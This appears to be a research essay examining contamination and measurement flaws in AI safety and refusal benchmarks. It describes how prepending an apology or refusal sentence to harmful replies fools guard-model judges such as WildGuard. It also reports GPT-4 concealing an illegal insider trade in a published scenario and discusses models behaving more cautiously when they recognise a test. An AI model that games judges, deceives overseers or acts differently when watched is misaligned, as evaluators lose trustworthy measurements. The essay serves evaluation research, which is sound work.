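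Tülu 3's supervised stage used 50,000 prompts each from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which together with the CoCoNot prompts made up about 12% of the total. Two of the six safety tests come directly from the datasets used in training, and the other four have looser connections to them. The table shows these connections and how far Tülu 3's supervised models were ahead of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta built from the same pretrained models.

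| Safety test | Connection with the training data | Lead at 8B, points | Lead at 70B, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Test split of WildGuardMix | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| WildJailbreakTest | Evaluation set of WildJailbreak | 21.1 | 29.4 |
| XSTest | Its question types served as models for some WildGuardMix prompts | −2.3 | 4.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Jailbreak texts that also occur in WildGuardMix and WildChat | 43.3 | 13.7 |
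| JailbreakTrigger | Some jailbreak texts in common with WildGuardMix and WildChat | 17.0 | 24.3 |
| HarmBench | Some prompts in common with WildJailbreak before cleaning | 15.6 | 18.2 |

If a shared source explained most of Tülu 3's advantage, the lead should be largest on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreakTest. At 70 billion parameters, the lead averages 24 points on those two tests and 15 on the other four. At 8 billion, it averages 17 points on those two and 18 on the other four. The comparison is rough because the smaller Tülu 3 model scored 99.2% on WildGuardTest, which left almost no room for a bigger lead there. The six tests also aren't independent, since Do-Anything-Now attaches its jailbreaks to requests from HarmBench.

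When Lambert and colleagues left out the safety data, the smaller model's safety average fell by 18 points. The data therefore raised the scores, but this result doesn't explain why. The data gave the model both examples of when to refuse and practice with the style of prompt that the tests use, so removing it would lower the scores even if the model had learned only the style.

To separate the two, the team would have needed a safety test unrelated to the training data that they hadn't consulted during development. They kept such "unseen" tests for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but say they had "no unseen safety evaluation".

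The unseen tests for other skills show how much this matters. The same experiment, removing one kind of data and retraining, gave opposite answers for mathematics and instruction following:

| Data removed | Score on a development test | Score on an unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH: 31.5 to 23.5 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 to 23.3 |
| Synthetic instructions, mathematics and code | IFEval: 72.8 to 53.6 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 to 18.0 |
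| Safety | Six-test average: 93.1 to 74.7 | None |

The mathematics data raised scores on both tests by similar amounts, so the model seems to have learned some mathematics. The synthetic instructions raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve the score on IFEval-OOD, which tests models on 52 kinds of constraint that aren't in IFEval. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to IFEval. IFEval-OOD is hard, so its low scores may hide some improvement, but a 19-point gain on IFEval with no measured gain on a similar test still suggests overfitting.

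The 18-point safety gain could resemble either case. The safety data looks more like the synthetic instructions in that both use training prompts that follow the design of a test. But refusing may be easier to generalise than obeying an unfamiliar formatting rule. Without an unseen safety test, we can't tell from the published scores which case applies.

### Practice at the task

Training on data that resembles a test can change comparisons between models even when everyone follows the rules. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the same amount of computation, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

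The researchers suspected that the newer models had simply been trained more on these kinds of questions. They fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The difference between newer and older models fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers also created the gap themselves by fine-tuning only some of the older models on this data. Those models gained a lead of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the older models on it. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gap on MMLU, because newer models had no lead on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the researchers rewrote those as multiple choice.

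Some differences in score remain even after models get equal practice at the task. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology did worse on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. When a filtered and an unfiltered model were given the same multiple-choice practice, the filtered one still did significantly worse. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), fine-tuned reasoning models scored an average of 27 points higher than their base models. Most of that lead disappeared once both were familiar with the task, but models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 kept an advantage.

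The equivalent for refusals would be to give every model the same refusal training before comparing them. This would show a researcher which pretrained model is easier to make safe, but not how a released model treats its users, because the extra training would change that behaviour. On MMLU, practice at the format hides what the model knows, but a refusal evaluation is meant to measure the tendency to decline, and there is no clean way to separate that tendency from the effect of practice.

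Developers usually check only for overlapping prompts. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model so that recognising harm makes it refuse, and compares it with six alternatives under jailbreak attacks on JailbreakBench requests. One alternative trains the model to prefer the safe reply in each of 3,000 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Chua and colleagues checked that none of the exact prompts in their attack tests were in this dataset, but acknowledge that the topics overlap.

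That alternative cut the average harmfulness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.43 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also increased the model's refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 11% to 49%. The model may have learned to avoid whole topics, but other explanations are possible, and the increase for Qwen 2.5 7B was smaller, from 9% to 17%. A check for exact prompts can't show whether a model has learned to avoid a topic or to recognise harm.

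The published check covers HARC's other training datasets but doesn't mention AdvBench, so it may also have missed some overlap. HARC uses 300 AdvBench prompts to find the internal patterns that it trains on, and some of JailbreakBench's requests come from AdvBench. The effect is probably small, since the method only averages the model's internal activity over those prompts.

### Judges that mistake refusal wording for safety

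A model can also score higher by giving responses that the judge favors. Lambert and colleagues used the guard model WildGuard to judge all six of Tülu 3's safety tests. WildGuard was trained on WildGuardMix, which also supplied one of those tests and training prompts for Tülu 3.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals among that dataset's 21,286 replies to harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". The dataset has no examples of a reply that refuses and then gives harmful help. A guard model trained on it could learn to classify a reply as safe from its refusal wording alone.

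To test this, the researchers took 282 harmful replies from WildGuardTest and added a one-sentence refusal to the start of each, leaving everything else unchanged. WildGuard had correctly flagged 67% of the original replies. For 38% of the 282, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, changed the verdict for 0.7%.

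More complete refusals had a stronger effect. A bare statement of inability changed 5% of the verdicts, a full sentence of refusal changed 21%, and an apology followed by a refusal changed 38%. The position of the sentence mattered less. On another test set, Aegis2 Test, putting a refusal at the end of the reply caused WildGuard to err more often than putting it at the start.

These errors could greatly change a reported score. Suppose two models both answer 10% of requests harmfully, and an evaluator uses WildGuard to count the harmful replies. If the first model answers plainly and WildGuard catches 67% of its harmful replies, the measured violation rate is 6.7%. If the second model apologises before every harmful reply, WildGuard catches only about 30% of them, and the measured rate is about 3%, less than half the first model's.

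Lambert and colleagues mostly counted refusals rather than harmful replies, and WildGuard's refusal labels were even easier to change. For 52% of the harmful replies, at least one of the three sentences made WildGuard change its label from compliance to refusal.

Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves and didn't measure how often models write such replies, so this doesn't show that Tülu 3's scores are wrong. A developer who repeatedly selects or trains models with a flawed judge will tend to favour replies that exploit the flaw, but how strong that tendency is in refusal training is an open question. Testing the model on new prompts wouldn't reveal the problem if the same judge scored the replies.

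Of the nine guard models tested, the two trained on data from Aegis2 did better and were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. Aegis2 includes 5,200 added safe replies that explain risks or offer alternatives as well as refusing, so its safe replies don't all sound alike. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data isn't public, were also affected, and the smaller versions were generally affected more.

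Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining by switching off a small share of a guard model's internal components. Across seven guard models, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16% to 3%, and accuracy on ordinary replies stayed about the same. An evaluator could run the basic experiment on a judge before relying on it, using only some known harmful replies and a few sentences to insert.

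### Why developers steer by these scores anyway

Developers need some way to choose between versions of a model, and a flawed safety score is better than none. A team that ignored safety tests until release wouldn't know whether its refusal training had worked or whether a later stage had undone it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task "acceptable–or, at least, unavoidable" rather than malpractice.

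Training data aimed at a test can also teach the skill the test is meant to measure, as Tülu 3's mathematics data seems to have done. Its safety data may have done the same. The supervised 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.4% on XSTest. A model that refused everything couldn't score that high, because more than half of the questions are harmless.

The Tülu 3 team didn't choose versions by safety score alone. Removing WildChat from the training data raised the safety average from 93.1 to 95.2, but the team kept the data because it improved most other skills. Later stages of training lowered the average to 85.5, and the Do-Anything-Now score fell from 88.3% to 62.0%, but the team still released that model. These choices suggest that the team probably wasn't gaming its safety tests.

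## Do models do worse on unseen prompts than on public ones?

In the two studies that compared guard models on public and new prompts, the models did much worse on the new ones, but those prompts were also harder or of a different kind. There is less evidence on chat models. Nobody seems to have published refusal rates for current chat models on both public prompts and equally difficult private ones, measured after the public ones had time to leak into training data. The closest studies tested models before this could have happened, or used a single scenario.

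### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found the largest reported gap. It tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. A response counted as correct if the model flagged a harmful prompt or passed a harmless one.

Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points. Young suggests contamination as one explanation but concedes that the study can't prove it.

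This result comes from tests of guard models, not chat models. A chat model may well decline a request that a guard model would pass. The result is still relevant to chat models, because the two kinds of model sometimes train on the same data, as WildGuard and Tülu 3 did.

The public figure also has a problem. Young describes the 1,300 public prompts as coming from JailbreakBench and two jailbreak collections, TrustAIRLab and jackhhao, but those three hold only 900 prompts. The total reaches 1,300 only if the public group also includes harmless conversations from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary chats. The paper's counts by source add up to 1,545, 100 too many, but its error rates fit a public group of 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts.

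This difference in mix can produce a gap by itself. A guard model that passed every prompt would be right on 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38.5%) and 10 of the 145 new ones (6.9%), a gap of about 32 points.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so we can estimate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The estimates below assume each model did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

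| Guard model | Reported gap, points | Estimated gap on harmful prompts, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 43 to 46 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 2 |

WildGuard is listed with a range because its published percentages are slightly inconsistent. The tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, has no gap in Young's table and caught only 4.5% of harmful prompts overall.

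For LlamaGuard-3-8B, nearly all of the reported gap comes from the easy, harmless chats. It caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones. The estimates at the bottom of the table are too small to distinguish from zero, since Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points. But five models still have gaps of 26 points or more, and Qwen3Guard's gets slightly larger, so the harmless chats can't explain those gaps.

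Models might do worse on the new prompts because those prompts are harder. Young wrote them to sound professional or sympathetic, and says that public prompts state their harmful purpose openly while the new ones hide it. The paper lists, as a limitation, a possible bias toward styles of attack that Young expected to succeed. We'd expect a guard model to do worse on subtle prompts than on blunt ones even if it had never seen either.

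Some of the labels are also debatable. One sample prompt is a request for a shop to accept a late return because of a death in the family, and another is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. The guard models passed 82% of the prompts in the first one's category and 88% in the second's, and Young counts every pass as an error. It's hard to see why a model trained to detect dangerous content should flag the return request.

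Young's results for the public prompts suggest that difficulty matters a lot. Averaged over all the guard models, error rates on these prompts were 9% to 28% for the JailbreakBench categories, but 57% for the TrustAIRLab jailbreaks and 55% for the jackhhao ones. The TrustAIRLab error rate was high even though those prompts come from the research behind the Do-Anything-Now test, whose texts turn up in several public training datasets. For the new attack categories that Young lists, error rates ran from 77% to 97%. The difference between the two kinds of public prompt was therefore about as large as the difference between public jailbreaks and new ones.

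An awkward instruction format is unlikely to have caused Qwen3Guard's drop, because the model's overall accuracy changed by only 1 point when Young rewrote its instructions in the formats of other guard models.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. That seems wrong as a general rule, because a model that guessed at random would have no gap between its scores on public and new prompts. Granite caught about half of the harmful prompts in both groups and was right on only 66% of the harmless ones. The two models' scores on the new prompts, 49.7% for Granite and 33.8% for Qwen3Guard, are a more useful comparison than their gaps.

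### A detector that went from perfect to zero

*GuardNet* (2026), a paper on small detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it), reports an even more extreme result. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, where it flagged no harmful prompts.

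A fall that complete looks more like the result of a change of task than a loss of memorised answers. The harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of undisguised requests, and a detector of disguised attacks could reasonably flag none of them without having overfitted.

*GuardNet* also describes the JailbreakBench prompts as unseen by every detector tested. That is doubtful, because JailbreakBench is public and 45 of its 100 harmful requests came from older public sets. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also uses JailbreakBench to validate its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, but leaves out those 45 requests. The other 55 are held out only from the method's own pool of prompts, and a chat model's developer could have trained on them at any time since April 2024.

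### How many different prompts AdvBench contains

If many prompts in a public benchmark are near-copies, its score is also less precise than a score from the same number of distinct prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) embedded each of AdvBench's 520 prompts and compared every pair by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt was above a chosen threshold.

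At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench prompts were near-identical to another prompt. At 0.99, which picks out almost exact copies, over 11% still matched another prompt. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with 84% of HarmBench prompts and nearly 94% of problems in a sample of the same size as AdvBench from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

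The main weakness of the analysis is that the threshold is a judgement call. Two prompts can have similar embeddings because they ask for the same thing or because they share a sentence pattern, and AdvBench's prompts are all phrased as commands. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should be less affected by shared openings, but the figure for 0.85 probably still includes some pairs with different content, so the figures for 0.95 and 0.99 are more reliable.

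For their own tests of chat models, they merged all groups of duplicates above a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 prompts. They kept all 200 HarmBench requests at the same threshold, although they report that HarmBench is only 85% unique there. This makes their HarmBench figures harder to interpret.

To see what merging does to a score, suppose a model always gives the same verdict to every prompt in a group. Then the test is only as precise as one with this many independent prompts:

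*n*ₑ = *n*² / (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …)

Here *n* is the number of prompts and each *m* is the size of one group. A unique prompt counts as a group of one. If AdvBench's 207 groups were all the same size, *n*ₑ would be 207. Unequal groups make it smaller. If 150 prompts stood alone and the other 370 formed 57 groups of equal size, *n*ₑ would be about 106.

If the true refusal rate is 90%, the standard error is 1.3 points for 520 independent prompts, 2.1 points for 207 and 2.9 points for 106. Models don't always respond to near-copies the same way, so the actual error is somewhere in between. It is still much larger than the usual formula gives, so someone comparing an AdvBench score with a score on new prompts could easily mistake noise for a real difference.

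Duplicates also make a partial leak more serious. Suppose a test consists of groups of five near-copies, and a random tenth of its prompts end up in training data. The chance that a group has at least one leaked prompt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If training on one prompt is enough for a model to refuse the other four in its group, a 10% leak affects about 41% of the test.

Near-duplicates also contaminate a random split of AdvBench. Over 45% of its prompts have a near-duplicate in the dataset. If half the prompts are used for training, each of these prompts in the other half has at least a 50% chance of having a near-duplicate in the training half. More than a fifth of the supposedly unseen prompts would therefore have a near-duplicate in training.

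Golchin and Wetter also found that chat models largely stop refusing harmful requests that have been reworded to remove overtly alarming language. This shows that the models depend on surface cues, but not that the prompts leaked, because a model that had never seen AdvBench could depend on the same cues.

### Gaps between prompts that nobody has trained on

A gap between a model's scores on public and unseen prompts is evidence of contamination only if it is larger than the gap we'd see without contamination. Two sets of prompts are rarely equally difficult, even when the same team wrote both, and several studies give some idea of how much they can differ.

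A model's violation rate can differ widely between two public benchmarks. Across ten chat models, Golchin and Wetter measured average violation rates of 3.9% on AdvBench's 207 distinct prompts and 10.6% on HarmBench, using the prompts' original wording. The rates were 17.9% and 36.0% for Grok 4, and 4.4% and 21.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. If HarmBench had been a private test, those two models would have had public-private gaps of 18 and 17 points. Unequal leakage could have contributed to these gaps, but so could unequal difficulty.

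*AgentHarm* (2024) comes closer to an uncontaminated baseline. It tests whether models working as agents, with tools such as web search and email, will carry out harmful tasks. The paper that introduced the benchmark gives results for both its public and private parts, so the models could hardly have trained on either. The harm score measures how well an agent carried out the harmful tasks.

| Model | Refusal rate, public | Refusal rate, private | Gap, points | Harm score, public | Harm score, private |
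|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 2.3% | −1.5 | 62.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 17.4% | 4.6 | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 49.2% | −0.3 | 48.4% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7 | 11.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 64.4% | 11.7 | 20.7% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 66.7% | 18.5 | 14.4% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 73.5% | 11.7 | 13.5% | 12.0% |

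The three OpenAI models refused at almost the same rate on public and private tasks, while all four Claude models refused 12 to 18 points less often on the private ones. If someone had run this comparison two years later, the Claude results would have looked like good evidence of contamination, especially because the gap would have seemed specific to one developer.

Harm scores barely differ between the public and private tasks, so the Claude models don't seem much more dangerous on the private ones. Among runs in which the judge found no refusal, Claude 3 Opus had a harm score of 72.2% on public tasks and 30.8% on private ones. On the private tasks it apparently produced more replies that were neither clear refusals nor successful attempts. Either the model did these tasks badly or the judge missed some refusals, and we can't tell which from the refusal rate alone.

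The gap also depends on how the evaluator prompts the model. When *AgentHarm* added a fixed jailbreak text to every task, Claude 3 Opus refused 41.7% of the public tasks and 55.3% of the private ones, a gap of 13.6 points. Without the jailbreak, it refused the public tasks more often, by 18.5 points. Some of this reversal is probably chance, since the benchmark includes several versions of the same task and so has fewer independent items than its size suggests.

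A judge can create a gap between the two sets of prompts if a model refuses differently on each. *Benchmark Contamination* compares five models on a public benchmark and on families of unpublished prompts. One of the models, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, often refused in a way that keyword-based scoring didn't recognise, which raised its measured violation rate by 39 points.

Rewording prompts keeps their content the same, so it should cause smaller differences. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chat models misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing a stored fact into an unrelated conversation. It compares failure rates on 50 items with those on paraphrases of the same items. On the test of unrelated conversations, the failure rate went from 36% on the originals to 34% on the paraphrases for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 68%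 to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 100% and GPT-5.2 at 52%.

Each of the 50 items is worth 2 points, so the largest of these changes is four items. The tests show that recent chat models behave much the same on paraphrases, at least on a benchmark too new for them to have been trained on. They don't measure refusal of harmful requests, which may be more sensitive to wording.

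Uneven scores within a public test are weaker evidence. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety tests for chat models, compares each model's scores on its best and worst categories within a test. The average difference was 47 points for jailbreaks but only 13.6 for a test of robustness to unusual inputs. The paper interprets this as "behavioral overfitting", meaning that models have learned to refuse familiar kinds of harm and little else. That could be right, but some categories are harder than others, and the comparison includes no private prompts. The difference between the best and worst scores also tends to grow with the number of categories, even when scores vary only by chance.

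### A published scenario that made models behave worse

The studies so far assume that exposure to a safety test raises a model's score on it. Exposure could also lower the score, because text about a safety test often describes models failing it, and a model that learned from such text might copy the failure.

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, by the research group Aithos, reports a possible example of models doing worse on unseen prompts. It uses a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published in November 2023, in which a model can trade on inside information. In the original research, GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then concealed the reason for it. Aithos wrote 200 paraphrases of the scenario: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It ran each version 100 times on every model and counted how often the model broke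 the rule against insider trading.

Claude Sonnet 4 never did so on any version. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the published wording but almost never with the much shorter or much longer paraphrases. Llama 3.3 did so in over 85% of runs with the published wording, the highest rate in the study, and in almost none with the much shorter paraphrases. A researcher who used only the published prompt would have judged Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 far less safe than they were on many of the alternative wordings.

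Aithos suggests that training on the published scenario may have created these weak spots. But an effect of prompt length fits Qwen 3's results at least as well. Its violation rate was about as high on paraphrases of similar length as on the original, so the exact wording doesn't seem to matter much. Llama 3.3 has a clearer peak at the published wording, but its rates were also high, and quite variable, on the longer paraphrases. Only the much shorter ones reliably prevented the illegal trade, but they may leave out details that make the trade tempting, which would make them a different test.

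Results from older models are a more serious objection to the exposure explanation. Claude 3 Haiku and several others also misbehaved most on the published wording and on versions of similar length. Aithos acknowledges that Haiku shouldn't have had access to the scenario when it was trained, so exposure can't explain why it shows the same pattern. Aithos proposes instead that the original wording happens to be especially likely to cause misbehaviour in older models, and that exposure then strengthened the effect in newer ones.

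The first half of that explanation may be enough. Researchers publish scenarios that produce striking results, so a published wording is likely to produce worse behavior than the average paraphrase, regardless of training data. Refusal benchmarks that keep only the prompts on which some model failed have the same bias. This bias makes public prompts harder than new ones and could hide a gap in the opposite direction caused by contamination.

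This is also a single scenario, so running it 100 times gives a precise violation rate for that wording but little evidence about other published prompts. It does show that contamination doesn't always make a safety score too high. If a model does equally well on public and private prompts, exposure may still have raised its score on some public prompts and lowered it on others.

### Which comparisons matched difficulty best

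*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, with 12,000 practice prompts that developers can use and 12,000 official prompts that stay confidential. Both sets are random draws from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard, so neither should be noticeably harder. This benchmark has the best-matched prompts, but no one has published the gap between models' scores on the two sets.

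Sets this large could reveal a very small gap. If a model's true violation rate is 5%, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. In practice the standard error would be somewhat larger, because the companies that supplied the prompts could write several variants of one idea.

Because both sets come from the same suppliers, a small gap would be good evidence that a model hadn't just memorised the practice prompts, but it wouldn't rule out overfitting to the suppliers' style. Testing on new prompts from an unrelated source could detect such overfitting, but the two sets might then again differ in difficulty.

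*Technical Users*, MLCommons' guide to the benchmark, says the offline practice test should "broadly have the same statistical performance" as the official one. This is an expectation rather than a measured result. The offline version also uses a different judge, so a difference in scores could come from the judge instead of the prompts. An online practice version uses the official judge and would give a fairer comparison. MLCommons also has reserve prompts, partly to look for signs of overfitting.

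The table ranks the comparisons from best to worst matched. A positive gap means that a model did better on the public prompts.

| Source | What it tested | How the other prompts relate to the public ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AILuminate* | Chat systems | Random draw from the same pool | None published |
| *PersistBench* | Chat models' use of memory | Paraphrases of the same 50 items | −6 to 8 points |
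| *AgentHarm* | Chat models as agents | Private part of the same benchmark, before any exposure | −2 to 18 points without a jailbreak |
| Aithos | Chat models, one scenario | Paraphrases of a wording known to cause misbehaviour | Strongly negative for Llama 3.3 against much shorter versions, zero for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Young | Guard models | New prompts, written to be subtler | 2 to 61 points on harmful prompts |
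| *GuardNet* | One small detector | A different benchmark, and probably a different task | From a perfect F1 score to zero |

The two largest gaps come from the two worst-matched comparisons, as we'd expect if difficulty explained much of them. Those comparisons are also the only two that tested guard models, which may be more prone to overfitting because they train on little except harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's 61-point gap is much larger than any in the *AgentHarm* baseline, so some overfitting seems likely, but it is unclear whether the model overfitted to particular prompts or to a blunt style of asking. For chat models, an unexplained gap of 10 or even 15 points on a few hundred prompts would be weak evidence of contamination, since *AgentHarm* found gaps that large before anyone could have trained on its tasks.

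## How can contamination be told apart from other causes of a gap?

Outsiders can seldom prove that contamination caused a gap between public and new prompts. Their best evidence is usually a gap clearly larger than in models finished before the public prompts appeared. Evaluation awareness could also explain that difference, because newer models seem to recognise tests more often.

### What each cause predicts

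A model might refuse public prompts more often than new ones because the new ones are harder, or because it reacts to alarming words that are more common in the public set. The judge model may misclassify replies to one set more often than the other, or the new set may include requests that the developer's policy allows. The model may recognise the public prompts as a test and behave more cautiously.

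| Cause of the gap | Gap in models finished before the public set appeared | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Smaller | Gap remains when both sets are random draws from one pool |
| Harder new prompts | About the same | Gap disappears when both sets come from one pool |
| Surface cues | About the same, if the older models react to the same cues | Model also refuses harmless prompts that contain the alarming words |
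| Different judge or policy | About the same, if their replies and policy are similar | Gap changes when people reread the replies, or comes from a few topics |
| Evaluation awareness | Probably smaller | Gap narrows when the new prompts look just as much like a test |

These causes can overlap. For example, training on AdvBench could make a model depend more on AdvBench's style of wording, in which case contamination and surface cues would both contribute to the gap.

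Judge error is the easiest cause to check, since people can reread a sample of replies from each set. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent replies to safety prompts, and that automated judges labelled those replies unreliably. Their conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could change with the benchmark or the judge.

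Policy disagreements are more likely on some topics than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that they were valid measures of concrete kinds of harm but much less so of kinds that depend on norms or context. If most of a gap comes from prompts about harms that depend on norms or context, differing judgements about what counts as harmful are a likelier cause than leaked prompts.

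### Searching the data and asking the model

The most direct check is to search the training data, but few developers publish it, and string matching misses paraphrases. Published searches are also hard to compare. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that the analyses of GPT-3's training data and of C4, a public web corpus, matched word sequences of different lengths and cleaned the text differently. A match shows that the prompt was in the data, but not that it changed the model's behaviour.

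If the training data isn't public, an auditor can give a model the start of a test item and see whether it completes the rest from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a large audit of this kind. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source Python project. The original human-written fixes are also public.

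For every task, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task and its solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. In cases rated as strong contamination, a second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the details away, and people then reviewed these cases.

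All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini generated details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID number. The audit gives examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so it doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory.

Some evidence suggested that exposure helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. The model had apparently learned about the parameter from the project's release notes.

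The benchmark had faulty tasks as well as contamination. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination using the same questioning. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

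A similar audit of a refusal benchmark would have less evidence to draw on, because the correct response to every harmful prompt is a refusal, whereas a coding task has a distinctive solution that a model is unlikely to produce by chance. The auditor could only test whether the model had memorized the wording of the prompts, or details such as their order in the published list. A model might also decline to repeat a harmful prompt it had memorized, and so appear uncontaminated.

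### Why a model can learn from a prompt it can't recite

Post-training on a prompt mostly teaches a model to refuse it rather than memorise it. In supervised training, developers usually adjust the model only to make the example reply more likely, so it gets no practice at predicting the prompt. Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for its replies, not for reproducing the prompts.

Suppose the bookseller trains the chatbot on "Write a summary of *The Glass Orchard* that reveals who took the necklace", paired with a polite refusal. An auditor then asks it to complete "Write a summary of *The Glass Orchard* that". The chatbot might well answer "covers the main themes", because it learned to refuse the test prompt but never learned to predict the prompt's wording.

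In pretraining, by contrast, a model that reads a web page listing harmful prompts may memorise them without learning to refuse any. Magar and Schwartz, whose work Braun summarises, found that a model can memorise a test item without exploiting it. An auditor who tests only for recited text could therefore miss an inflated refusal score in one model and wrongly report inflation in another.

### Membership inference

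Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probability the model assigns to it. This requires token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

It also works badly at this scale. Braun cites an evaluation by Duan and colleagues on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, in which such methods did barely better than chance. Each text was a tiny part of a huge corpus that the models were trained on about once, and near-copies made it unclear which texts counted as part of it.

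Some better results for membership inference came from unfair comparisons. If all the suspect texts are older than the comparison texts, a classifier can separate the two sets by topic and style. Das and colleagues did this on several popular membership inference tests without using the language model. A classifier could probably separate AdvBench's machine-written commands from prompts that people wrote in 2026 just as easily.

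Braun therefore requires that someone who sees only the texts can't guess better than chance which set each came from. One way to achieve this is to split a pool of items at random before training and withhold half. Another is to commission a matched set, which most benchmarks lack. GSM1k is such a set for the mathematics test GSM8K. Its problems match GSM8K's in how many people could solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers.

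Even well-matched sets may not be enough. Braun tested whether a classifier could detect familiar items from a model's internal activity, and it found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Only one result at first looked significant, and its *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction for surface differences.

A method by Oren and colleagues detects contamination using the order of a benchmark's items. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones, it was probably trained on the file. This is a valid significance test, but it would miss most contamination in post-training, where developers normally shuffle the examples.

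### Rewording the public prompts

An evaluator can also reword the public prompts and see whether the model refuses the new versions less often. If the model has learned to refuse only the published wording, its refusal rate should fall. This test requires only the ability to send prompts.

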